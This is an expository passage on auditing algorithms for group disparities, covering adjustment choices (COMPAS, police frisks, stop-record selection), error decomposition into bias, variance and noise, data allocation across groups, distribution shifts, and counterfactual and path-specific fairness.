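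Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the estimated effect of age and tried to predict the rest of each score, with and without race as an input. Adding race barely improved the predictions. In a linear model, for example, it reduced the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a small gain in accuracy is compatible with a noticeable difference between the groups' average scores. If two groups of equal size differed by about 0.2 points on average, knowing a person's group would produce roughly this gain. A 0.2-point gap is more than half the effect of the six-year age difference. Rudin and colleagues also had no data on two components of the score, one covering work and education and the other covering substance abuse. They acknowledge that nobody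 outside the company can check their reconstruction.

Northpointe objected that its published formula, which showed a straight-line effect of age, was only an informal description. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) take this as support for their claim that the effect is curved. Northpointe also complained that their tests without age still included age at first arrest. They reply that they could not find any effect of age at first arrest.

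Their argument greatly weakens the regression as evidence that COMPAS penalises Black defendants for something other than age and criminal history. It does not cast doubt on the gap in error rates, because counting false positives requires no assumption about age. But age may explain part of that gap. A rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under has a false positive rate about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, compared with a gap of 21 points for COMPAS.

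Rudin and colleagues go further, arguing that the unadjusted error rates are not evidence of bias either, because the journalists implied, by adjusting for age and criminal history, that a score based only on these would be fair. But someone can accept that age explains much of the gap and still object to a court whose mistakes fall mainly on one group. And if police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, adjusting for criminal history hides part of the unfairness.

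### Adjusting for too much

The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this mistake included-variable bias. It is the opposite of omitted-variable bias, where an analyst fails to adjust for something relevant, such as a payment history that loan officers saw but did not record. Controlling for schooling in the Griggs case would cause included-variable bias. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives another example, in which US lenders denied mortgages to people in minority neighbourhoods. An analysis that controlled for neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, even though the lenders used neighbourhood to discriminate.

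One study examined 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe the person has a weapon. They frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. Before adjustment, the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for the two minority groups as for white people. After controlling for everything the officers recorded before the frisk, the ratio fell to about 1.2.

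The recorded reasons for a stop include "furtive movements". Suppose officers record this for 60% of Black pedestrians and 30% of white pedestrians, and frisk 80% of the people they record it for and 30% of everyone else. They will frisk 60% of the Black pedestrians and 45% of the white ones. Controlling for furtive movements eliminates this gap. But if 2% of people carry a weapon whether or not an officer records furtive movements, those movements don't justify the extra frisks.

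Jung and colleagues propose comparing people who pose the same risk. They first use all the recorded information to estimate the chance that a frisk would find a weapon. Then they compare frisk rates between groups, controlling only for this estimate. A feature such as furtive movements can therefore explain a gap only to the extent that it predicts weapons. Finally, they test how sensitive the result is to things that officers noticed but did not record, such as suspicious answers to questions.

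To test the method, they simulated frisks in which race played no direct part. A regression that controlled for every variable showed almost no disparity. But among people with the same risk, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians as for white ones, because the simulated officers relied on features that predicted risk poorly. In the real data, too, the risk-adjusted disparities were substantially larger than those from the regression with every control variable. An estimated 2.7% of the white people police stopped had a weapon, compared with 1.5% of the Black people.

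Neither analysis is wrong in itself. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, which is an unjustified adverse effect on a group regardless of intent. Controlling for everything is closer to a test for disparate treatment, while controlling for risk is closer to a test for disparate impact. The risk-based method works best when a decision has one clear aim and a well-measured outcome, as a search for weapons does. It would be harder to apply to university admissions, where people disagree about what makes a good student.

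Jung and colleagues show that comparing success rates can also fail as a test for discrimination. The test treats a higher repayment rate among a bank's Black borrowers as a sign that the bank may demand more of Black applicants than of white applicants. Suppose white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A bank that approves everyone with at least a 90% chance applies the same standard to both groups, yet its Black borrowers will repay 99% of the time and its white borrowers 95%.

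### Records that begin with a police stop

Police records create a further problem because they usually include only people whom officers stopped. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020), Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo argue that if race affects who gets stopped, comparisons among stopped people can hide discrimination. In this invented example, police encounter 1,000 Black and 1,000 white civilians:

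| | Black civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for serious suspicion | 100 | 100 |
| Uses of force in these stops | 50 (50%) | 40 (40%) |
| Stops for minor reasons | 300 | 100 |
| Uses of force in these stops | 30 (10%) | 5 (5%) |
| Uses of force in all stops | 80 of 400 (20%) | 45 of 200 (22.5%) |
| Uses of force in all encounters | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 45 of 1,000 (4.5%) |

Officers use force more often against Black civilians in both minor and serious stops. But they stop many more Black civilians for minor reasons, and such stops seldom involve force. The combined records therefore make it look as though police treat Black civilians slightly better. Being stopped is a collider, since race and the seriousness of the situation both affect it, and the records include only people who were stopped.

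If officers recorded how serious each situation was, an analyst could compare similar stops and find the harsher treatment. The comparison would still leave out the force that resulted from unnecessary stops. If police had stopped only 100 Black civilians for minor reasons, there would have been 20 fewer uses of force against Black people, which is more than half of the difference of 35 between the groups.

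Researchers still debate this problem, in works including *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020) and *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020). One possible reply is that analysts can still use records of stops to answer a narrower question, about what officers do after a stop. This works only if the Black and white people officers stop are comparable after adjusting for the recorded circumstances, which is doubtful if they stop Black people on weaker grounds. The frisk study has the same limit because it covers only people officers had already stopped.

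The other way forward is to find data on encounters that did not lead to a stop. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) stresses the value of mobility data, which show where people spend their time. Such data could help researchers estimate how often members of each group come across the police, although being near an officer is not the same as attracting suspicion.

### Breast scans from several sources

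Medical datasets often combine patients from several hospitals or trials, so auditors have another variable to consider, the source of each patient's data. MAMA-MIA contains MRI scans of 1,506 women with breast cancer from four earlier collections. *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) compared a model's tumour outlines with those of expert radiologists, using two measures of accuracy. The Dice score measures how much the two outlines overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. HD95 measures how far apart their boundaries are, leaving out the largest 5% of distances.

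Adjusting for the source of the scans shrank the ethnic disparity in HD95 by 64.0% but the disparity in Dice scores by only 6.2%. The researchers conclude that the HD95 disparity came largely from differences between sources and that the Dice disparity is "intrinsic". The second conclusion is too strong, because differences in tumour type or size could remain after adjusting for source, and the ethnic difference in Dice scores across the whole dataset was not statistically significant to begin with.

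Pooling the sources also hid disparities. An outline counted as good if its Dice score was in the top quarter. The gap between ethnic groups in the rate of good outlines was 3.0 percentage points overall but 10.0 points in one of the four collections. A group can have poor results in one collection and still have a normal average if its other scans come from collections where the model works well. The larger gap could also be due to chance, since only 5.7% of the patients were Asian (about 86 women) and 3.4% belonged to other small minorities.

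The evidence of worse performance for younger women is stronger. The average Dice score was 0.81 for women under 40 and 0.86 for women over 55, and the age effect remained significant after adjusting for source. Parikh and colleagues also trained a new model on equal numbers of young, middle-aged and older women, but a gap of 0.04 remained, so under-representation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They suggest the cause may be physiological, since younger women tend to have denser breast tissue, which makes tumours harder to outline. However, age explained only about 1% of the variation in Dice scores, so it is a poor predictor of how well the model will do on any one patient's scan.

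If dense tissue is the cause, it is a mediator between age and accuracy. Adjusting for it would help explain the gap, but young women would still get worse outlines. *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (2026), a competition based on the same dataset, reports fairness by age, menopausal status and breast density without assuming that any of them causes differences in performance.

### Choosing what to adjust for

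Analysts should start with the question when choosing variables, because the same variable can be right for one question and wrong for another. They should then draw a causal graph that includes important unrecorded variables and whatever determines who enters the data.

| Question | Adjust for | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Does group membership affect the decision by any route? | Common causes of group membership and the decision | Anything that group membership affects |
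| Does it affect the decision other than through a particular mediator? | That mediator, and common causes of the mediator and the decision | Other mediators |
| Are people who pose the same risk treated differently? | An accurate estimate of risk | Other features, unless they serve a separate legitimate aim |

For the first question, Judea Pearl's back-door criterion gives an exact rule for choosing which variables to adjust for. A set of variables is sufficient if it includes nothing that group membership affects and blocks every path that starts with an arrow into group membership. A set blocks a path if it includes a non-collider on the path, or if the path contains a collider and the set includes neither that collider nor anything the collider affects. Few recorded variables cause a person's race or sex, so there is often nothing to adjust for, and the raw gap is the right answer if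 the records are not selective.

The second question is harder because of Kruskal's objection. An auditor who adjusts for department also has to adjust for anything that affects both department choice and admission. If group membership also affects one of those common causes, simple adjustment no longer works, and the auditor needs methods that divide a disparity into separate causal pathways.

Suppose an auditor asks whether a bank treats women unfairly. To find out how much less likely women are to get a loan, the auditor should compare all applicants without adjusting for income, because lower pay may be one reason for the gap. To find out whether the bank treats men and women with the same income differently, the auditor should adjust for income and for anything that affects both income and approval, such as education. To find out whether the bank refuses women who are as likely to repay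 as the men it approves, the auditor needs an estimate of each applicant's risk. All three comparisons should include rejected applicants as well as approved ones. The auditor should report the raw gap next to any adjusted one and explain what each measures.

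## Finding the source of an error gap between groups

An error gap can come from an ill-suited model, too few examples or an outcome that is hard to predict. Each cause has a different remedy, so an auditor who measures a gap needs to work out how much of it comes from each.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's expected error into three parts:

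expected error = bias + variance + noise

Imagine a developer who draws many training samples of the same size and trains a model on each. Bias is the error of the models' average prediction, measured against the best prediction that anyone could make from the same features. This is a different sense of the word from "biased data". Variance measures how far the individual models' predictions stray from their average. Noise is the error that remains even with the best prediction. The gap between two groups is the sum of three differences:

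gap = (bias_B − bias_A) + (variance_B − variance_A) + (noise_B − noise_A)

Suppose a hospital predicts how many days patients will stay, and measures error by the squared difference between the predicted and actual stay. If half the patients in each group stay 6 days and half stay 10, the best prediction is 8 days.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual stays | 6 or 10 days | 6 or 10 days |
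| Predictions from different training samples | 7 or 9 days | 9 or 13 days |
| Bias | 0 | 9 |
| Variance | 1 | 4 |
| Noise | 4 | 4 |
| Expected squared error | 5 | 17 |

The predictions for group B average 11 days, which is 3 days too many, so the bias is 3² = 9. Each prediction is 2 days from that average, so the variance is 4. Each actual stay is 2 days from the best prediction, so the noise is also 4. Bias accounts for 9 of the gap of 12 between the groups, and variance accounts for the other 3.

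Yes-or-no predictions need a slightly different formula because variance can reduce their error. If a model usually gives the wrong answer for some kind of person, a training sample that changes the answer makes it right.

If the groups differ greatly in bias, a developer can try another model. For example, a model that fits a straight line may suit one group but not another whose outcomes follow a curve. If they differ in variance, the developer can collect more cases from the group with the higher variance. If they differ in noise, the developer can add variables that help to predict outcomes for the group with more noise. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a model can close the gap without new information only if its predictions have more bias or variance than the best possible ones. A developer who forces the error rates to be equal may therefore do so by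 making predictions worse for the group with the lower error.

The method assumes the recorded outcomes are correct. It would not detect a problem in a model that predicts medical costs equally well for Black and white patients, even if a hospital uses those costs as a stand-in for illness.

### Estimating the parts from learning curves

A developer has only one dataset, but can train a model on subsets of different sizes and plot each group's error against the number of training cases, n. Chen and colleagues fit a curve of this form for each group:

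error(n) = α × n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as the data grow, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. Suppose the error is 0.10 + 1/√n for group A and 0.14 + 2/√n for group B. With 100 cases from each group, the errors are 20% and 34%, a gap of 14 percentage points. With 10,000 cases from each, they are 11% and 16%, a gap of 5 points. More data of the same kind would not reduce the gap below 4 points.

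The remaining error δ combines noise with any bias that the model keeps however much data it has. Developers can help separate the two by training a second model on the same data. Noise does not depend on the model, so it cancels out when they compare the two models' errors. They can also estimate a rough range for the noise by checking how often outcomes differ between people with nearly identical features.

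Chen and colleagues first tried these methods on census records of 32,561 people, predicting whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. They left sex out of the features.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| False negative rate | 38.8% | 44.8% |
| Estimated range for noise | 10% to 19% | 4% to 7% |

Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates by 40%. The fitted curves suggested that unlimited data would narrow this gap to about 4 points but leave the gap in false positive rates at about 8 points, where it already was. Men's incomes also seem to have been harder to predict, perhaps partly because fewer women had high incomes, so a guess of "under $50,000" was more often right for women.

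To find which new variables might help, the researchers looked for subgroups with unusually large gaps. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, the model missed 41% of the women with high incomes but only 16% of the men. In other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. "Manager" may cover jobs with very different salaries, so a finer classification of these jobs could reduce the gap.

The second study predicted deaths in hospital from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 71%, so a group's share of the data was a poor predictor of the model's accuracy for that group. Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates even though they died at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%). More training data narrowed the gaps between some pairs of groups. Among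 cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, which suggests that better information about cancer might help. However, some of these subgroups were small, since Asian patients made up only 2.2% of the whole dataset.

A third study predicted book ratings from review text. The mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. In this case, the analysis suggested that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented gender could eliminate the gap.

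### Dividing a sample among groups

If more cases would help, a developer with a limited budget has to decide which group they should come from. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, extend the learning curve to include data from other groups:

error for group g = σ_g² × n_g^(−p) + τ_g² × n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of training cases from group g, and n is the total number from all groups. If σ_g is large, reducing the group's error takes more cases from that group, but if τ_g is large, cases from any group help. The exponents p and q set how quickly the benefit of extra data declines.

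Suppose the developer wants the lowest average error across the whole population, in which group g has share γ_g. With n fixed, only the first term depends on how the developer divides the sample. At the best division, moving one case from one group to another no longer helps, so γ_g × σ_g² / n_g^(p+1) must be the same for every group. Each group's share of the sample should therefore be proportional to:

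(γ_g × σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

In the earlier example, a bank has 2,000 training records and group B makes up 5% of borrowers. If σ is the same for both groups and p is 1, the shares are proportional to √0.05 and √0.95. Group B should then get about 19% of the sample, or 373 records, compared with 100 in a sample that matches the population's proportions. If p is 0.5, it should get 246. Starting from the proportional sample with p at 1, adding one record from group B would reduce the overall error 19 times as much as adding one from group A. The bank should therefore over-represent the smaller group even if it cares only about average error. If it wants to protect the group with the highest error, it may need to go further.

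Rolf and colleagues varied the mix of groups in five datasets, including skin images grouped by patients' age and book reviews grouped by genre. The overall error hardly changed across a wide middle range of mixes, but the errors for individual groups could change a lot. A developer can therefore often improve results for one group with little increase in overall error. Giving extra weight to the smaller group's records during training helped most when that group was very small, but starting with a better mix of data helped more. For the book reviews, the extra weight increased the error.

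The formula is less reliable for exact numbers. In one test, the researchers used 5,000 book reviews to recommend the mix of genres for a larger sample. On average, their recommendation gave a lower error for the worse-off genre than either an even split or the population's proportions. But when they repeated the test with ten different initial samples and a target of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost 0% to 82%.

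The formula also assumes that extra data never hurt, which was false for the skin images. One study supplied 7,401 benign images and no others to the training set of 16,965. Leaving out that study's images raised the AUC on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905.

More recent experiments show how much the benefit of adding a group's data can vary. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained models on 11 mixes of two groups, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100% and the total number of cases fixed. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not this training included any of them. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on images from that source.

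The usual explanations did not predict these differences. More data did not help some groups that were rare in the model's initial training data, or some of the groups for which the initial model performed worst.

Alloula and colleagues suggest looking at the model's internal features instead. If the features are similar for people in both groups who have the same outcome, what the model learns from one group carries over to the other. If they are very different, the model needs data from both. They prove a version of this for models in which only the last layer changes, and find that the distance between the groups' features correlates with how much the mix of groups matters. A developer could measure this distance before paying for new data, though the evidence that the distance causes the effect is still preliminary.

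### Unequal error rates from the best possible model

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) questions the idea that a good model would have equal error rates across groups. It shows that disaggregated evaluation, which measures a model's performance separately for each group, can reveal a gap even when the data are representative and the model estimates each person's risk as accurately as the features allow.

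In this invented example, everyone has a true risk of either 20% or 60%. The model estimates each person's risk correctly and flags everyone whose risk is above 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 20% risk | 500 | 800 |
| People with a 60% risk, all flagged | 500 | 200 |
| People without the outcome | 600 | 720 |
| Of these, flagged | 200 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
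| People with the outcome | 400 | 280 |
| Of these, not flagged | 100 | 160 |
| False negative rate | 25% | 57% |

The false positive rate is three times as high in group A, although the model treats people with the same risk identically and its scores are correct in both groups. Group A has more people with a 60% risk, and 40% of them will be false positives. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the model has no bias or variance, so the whole gap comes from noise, and more records would not change it. Part of the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates could have arisen the same way.

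An auditor can check this by reweighting group B to match group A's even split of low-risk and high-risk people. Each low-risk person in group B gets a weight of 500/800 and each high-risk person a weight of 500/200. The weighted number of people in group B without the outcome is then 640 × 0.625 + 80 × 2.5 = 600, of whom 200 are false positives. This gives a false positive rate of 33%, the same as in group A.

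Pfohl and colleagues use a variant that compares each group with the whole population. To test group B, the auditor weights everyone by the chance that a person with the same risk belongs to group B. There are 1,300 low-risk people, 800 of them in group B, so each gets a weight of 800/1,300. Each of the 700 high-risk people gets a weight of 200/700. The weighted false positive rate for the population is 11%, which matches group B's actual rate. These weights are always between 0 and 1, so a few unusual people cannot dominate the result the way they can with inverse-probability weights.

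Removing the gap this way explains where it came from but does not show that it is fair. If more people in group A have a high risk because of past discrimination, innocent members of that group still face three times the chance of a false alarm.

### Four ways in which groups can differ

The example worked because only the mix of risks differed between the groups. Pfohl and colleagues call this covariate shift and compare it with three other ways groups can differ. The table shows what to expect from the best possible model that does not use group membership.

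| | What differs between groups | Calibrated in each group? | Equal error rates? | What to match to remove the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each combination of features is | Yes | No | Features or risk score |
| Outcome shift | The risk for people with the same features | No | No | Neither features nor outcomes are enough |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is | No | Yes | Outcomes |
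| Presentation shift | The features of people with the same outcome | No | No | Neither features nor outcomes are enough |

In covariate and outcome shift, the features help to cause the outcome, as when smoking causes heart disease. Outcome shift could arise if one group is exposed to an unrecorded danger at work. Suppose both groups in the earlier example are split evenly between the two kinds of features, but one kind carries a 60% risk in group A and an 80% risk in group B. The false positive rates will be 33% in group A and 20% in group B. Matching the groups on their features will not close this gap, because the features already match.

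In label and presentation shift, the outcome causes the features, as when a disease causes a symptom. As an example of label shift, suppose a test is positive for 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people in both groups, but half of group A is sick and a tenth of group B is. If the model flags everyone with a positive test, the false positive and false negative rates are 10% in both groups, but 90% of the flagged people in group A are sick, compared with 50% in group B. Presentation shift could arise if the disease is equally common in both groups but causes a rash that is harder to see on darker skin.

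Including each person's group as an input makes the best possible model calibrated in all four cases, but it can also create an error gap. In the label shift example, the model would now assign people who test positive a risk of 90% in group A and 50% in group B. A hospital that treats everyone above 60% would treat nobody in group B, so its false negative rate there would rise from 10% to 100%. A model can therefore have unequal error rates because it uses helpful information that a model with equal error rates leaves out.

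Matching can also help an auditor find out which case applies. If a gap in a group-blind model's performance remains after matching people on every feature, people with the same features have different risks in different groups. If a gap remains after matching people on their scores, the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups.

A model can pass these tests and still be very bad. In the first example, a model that flagged only the low-risk people would have false positive rates of 67% in group A and 89% in group B, and matching the mix of risks would remove this gap too. Analysts should therefore combine matching with learning curves and comparisons with other models, which can reveal a poor fit.

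Matching on features also becomes uninformative if the features reveal group membership almost perfectly. Nearly everyone who resembles a member of group B then belongs to group B, so the test compares the group with itself. This could be a problem for chest X-rays, because models can recognise race from them very accurately.

### What selection does to the tests

All these calculations assume that the data represent the target population. Even when they don't, the best model can still give correct risks if entry into the data depends only on information that the model uses, as in the earlier example of a bank with too many young customers in its records. Pfohl and colleagues also simulated what happens when entry depends on the outcome.

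In one simulation, the data included 80% of people with the outcome and 40% of those without it. Among 100 people with a true risk of 50%, the data would include 40 with the outcome and 20 without, so the model would learn a risk of 67%. The error is the same in both groups, so a given score still corresponds to the same true risk in each.

In another simulation, the data included 80% of people without the outcome in each group. They included 50% of people with the outcome in one group but only 25% in the other. For people with a true risk of 50%, the model would learn a risk of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. It would look well calibrated in the records, and matching people by score would show no problem. In the full population, though, the same score would mean different risks in the two groups. An auditor could discover this only with outside information about who is missing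 from the data.

### Simulated and census data

Pfohl and colleagues tested their theory by training models on 50,000 simulated people for each kind of shift and evaluating them on another 20,000. The results generally agreed with the theory. Using group membership improved predictions in every case except covariate shift and a case where the features already revealed the group. Matching the features removed the performance gaps only in those two cases.

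They then used census data from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. The share earning more than $50,000 ranged from 20% among Hispanic people to 50% among white people. Differences in features such as occupation, education and working hours explained much of the performance gap between racial and ethnic groups. Adding race and ethnicity improved the income predictions only slightly.

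For health insurance, including race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, and matching the other features generally did not explain the differences in performance. The explanation for an error gap can therefore change with what the model predicts, even in the same population. The causal graph behind real data is not known, so the tests can rule out some explanations but cannot establish the full cause.

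One result again suggests a problem with sample size. A combined category of Native American and Pacific Islander people made up less than 1% of the income data. Calibration errors were minor overall, but there was some evidence that people in this category had a different chance of a high income than other people with the same score. Adding race and ethnicity as a feature did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group reduced the difference. Developers have to try both a single model and separate ones, because separate models do not always help. In earlier preliminary tests by Chen and colleagues, they increased the error for every group because each model had less data to learn from.

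### The dispute over data and design

In June 2020, a debate about the causes of unfairness began after PULSE, a Duke University program that turns pixelated photos of faces into sharp ones, produced a white man's face from a photo of Barack Obama. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He explained that PULSE relied on a dataset of mainly white faces, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

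LeCun answered that he had not meant to do so. According to The Gradient's account, he listed five causes of societal bias in machine learning: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective it optimises and how people deploy it. He still considered data the main cause in modern systems, because neural networks learn their own features from raw inputs. He argued that choosing one standard type of model over another would not make a system intrinsically biased towards certain people.

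Good evidence supports LeCun's narrower claim about PULSE. According to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, PULSE's creators also blamed racially imbalanced training data, and after they retrained it on a more diverse dataset, its accuracy with respect to race was between 79% and 90%. But his general claim about models is too strong. Two models trained on the same records can differ in how well they fit each group, which the bias term measures. He also recommended showing the network each category equally often during training, which, as another researcher replied, is an algorithmic choice too.

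Gebru's objection went beyond the choice of model. In a tutorial that VentureBeat quoted in an opinion column, she said that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math", and that it is also about society. A version of PULSE with no error gap between races could still do harm if police treated its invented faces as pictures of real suspects.

Sara Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, gives technical reasons not to blame only the data. Real data are messy, and developers cannot always anticipate which features will cause problems. To rebalance a dataset, they need to know which groups matter and have a record of who belongs to each. Hooker therefore argues that developers should consider how their design choices affect people who are rare in the data.

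One such choice is compression, which removes or simplifies some of a model's parameters so that it needs less memory and computation. The parameters that matter least for average accuracy may be the ones that accuracy on a rare group depends on. Suppose a model is 95% accurate for every group, and compression reduces its overall accuracy to 94%. If the whole loss falls on a group that makes up 5% of the population, that group's accuracy drops to 75%.

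Differential privacy can have a similar effect. It limits how much any one person's record can influence the model, so the model still learns patterns that many records share but may miss rare ones. Training length also matters because a model may learn common patterns before rare ones.

These examples show that a model does more than reflect its data, but the data still matters. Compression and privacy protection are most likely to harm a group that has few records, so the design and the data cause the damage together. A developer could reduce it by changing either. There may be no single answer to what percentage of such a gap comes from the data, because the effects of the design and the data depend on each other.

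### Limits from the task, the model and the sample

In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) proves several theorems about limits on equal performance. They concern the ratio of the error outside a group to the error within it, where 1 means equality. Than argues that disparities can come from the task, the model or learning from a finite sample, which roughly correspond to noise, bias and variance.

The theorem about tasks concerns groups whose outcomes nobody can predict perfectly. Let e be the lowest possible error within the group and r the ratio. If r is no greater than 1, then:

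overall error ≥ r × e

Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population and its error cannot go below 30%, while everyone else's could be as low as 5%. The best overall error is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. To make r equal to 1, the system would have to raise everyone else's error to 30%, which would triple the overall error. This argument is close to Chen and colleagues' result about noise, although Than's version covers any non-negative loss. The argument holds for a fixed set of features. If a new medical test reduced the group's lowest possible error to 10%, making the error rates equal would raise the overall error much less.

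The theorem about models has the same form, but e is now the lowest error that any model of the chosen type can achieve for the group. If the type is too simple, even unlimited, balanced and perfectly accurate data will not help. This contradicts the strong form of the data argument. The theorem does not show how often real models are too simple, and Than leaves open how large these effects are in practice.

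The theorem about learning is weaker evidence than its description suggests. It shows that, for any learning method, there is some task with a perfect rule on which the expected ratio is at least 1/4. This bound alone does not rule out equal performance, since a ratio of 1 satisfies it, although Than presents it as proof that finite data make unequal performance unavoidable. The bound also describes the worst task for each method, which may not resemble lending or medicine.

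Than further argues that strict fairness can require exponentially more data. To avoid dividing by tiny errors, the theorem replaces the error within the group by a minimum value c whenever it falls below c. If p is the group's share of the population, it follows that:

worst-case expected overall error ≥ (1 − p) × c / 4

Than links a larger c to stricter fairness and concludes that strictness slows learning. However, the left-hand side does not depend on c, so the bound must also hold when c is 1. With p at 20%, every learning method then has a worst-case error of at least 20%, however much data it has and whether or not it is required to be fair. The bound reflects the fact that no method can learn every conceivable task, and does not show that fairness requires the extra data.

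## Separating direct, indirect and spurious sources of a disparity

An auditor may trace an error gap to noise, or find that a gap shrinks after adjusting for income, and still not know whether the gap is discriminatory. That depends partly on how group membership became associated with the decision, and very different causal processes can produce identical data.

### Two explanations for the same records

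Accounting for one more variable sometimes changes the explanation of a disparity, as department did in the Berkeley admissions data. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) constructed a pair of cases in which even a full record of the variables is not enough to identify the source of a disparity. In a lending version of the example, a lender scores applicants from two groups, coded as +1 and −1.

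In the payment-record case, group is associated with creditworthiness, and creditworthy people have better payment records. The most accurate score is the payment record plus the group code, so the lender raises or lowers people's scores based on their group. In the income case, group affects income, and the chance of repaying depends only on income, so the most accurate score is income itself.

With the numbers that Hardt and colleagues chose, an applicant with score R repays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2R)) in both cases. Group, score and repayment also have exactly the same joint distribution. Here are two applicants:

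| | Applicant in group +1 | Applicant in group −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Chance of repaying | 95% | 27% |
| Payment-record case | Record of 0.5, plus 1 for group | Record of 0.5, minus 1 for group |
| Income case | Income of 1.5 | Income of −0.5 |

The score fails equalized odds by the same amount in both cases. The lender can satisfy the criterion by subtracting the group code, which gives both applicants a score of 0.5. This removes a penalty for group membership in the payment-record case, but in the income case it gives people with the same income different scores because of their group.

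A dataset with both features would not show which explanation is right, because income could equal the payment record plus the group code under either one. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this. Even after people have agreed which variables are legitimate reasons for a difference, no criterion based only on the joint distribution can always determine whether group affects the most accurate prediction by some other route. The proof relies on exact numerical relationships that a researcher might dismiss as unlikely coincidences, but Kilbertus and colleagues argue that they arise naturally when someone designs a score as a formula of other variables. To choose between the explanations, the auditor needs outside knowledge, such as how people in each group come to have their incomes.

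### Counterfactual fairness

One way to use such knowledge is to ask how a system would have treated the same person as a member of another group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, start from a causal model in which each variable is a function of its causes and some unrecorded background factors, U. Let X be a person's recorded features, and let Ŷ(g′) be the prediction the person would receive if their group were g′. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every group g′ and every possible prediction y:

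P(Ŷ(g) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ(g′) = y | X = x, G = g)

Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one group also like red cars more, but they are no more aggressive than other drivers. Suppose half of drivers belong to that group (G = 1), and a driver's taste for red is X = 2G + U, where U is aggressiveness and has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups. Each driver's claims differ from the average by $100 × U.

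If the insurer uses only X, the best linear formula adds $50 × (X − 1) to the standard premium. Consider a driver in the group with X = 3, who pays $100 extra. The counterfactual calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the background factors from the facts: U = 3 − 2 = 1.
2. Change the group to G = 0 and leave U alone.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on group: X is now 1, so the extra charge is $0.

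The formula is therefore unfair by this definition, and leaving group out of the model caused the unfairness. If the insurer also uses group, the best formula becomes $100 × (X − 2G), which charges this driver $100 extra in both worlds.

The simplest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to use only variables that group membership does not affect. The criterion can rule out even perfect predictions. Suppose prejudiced employers refuse to hire some members of a group, who then default on loans because they have no income. A bank that predicted every default correctly would satisfy equalized odds but not counterfactual fairness, since some of these people would have repaid had they belonged to another group.

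If the background factors have the same distribution in every group, predictions based only on those factors will too. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) links the two criteria in its title. Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity can still differ when a permitted variable, such as age, is associated with group membership but not caused by it.

Counterfactual fairness can also hide discrimination, because it considers only the total effect of group membership. Suppose women in a company perform better than they would have as men, which adds $1,000 a year to their pay, but the company pays men $1,000 a year more for the same performance. Each woman earns what she would have earned as a man, so the criterion is satisfied. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, use a similar example to argue for measuring each effect separately.

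### Effects along particular paths

A path-specific effect is the result of changing group along some paths in the causal graph but not others. If Π is the chosen set of paths, the effect of changing group from g to g′ along Π is:

P(Y = 1 with g′ along Π and g elsewhere) − P(Y = 1 with g everywhere)

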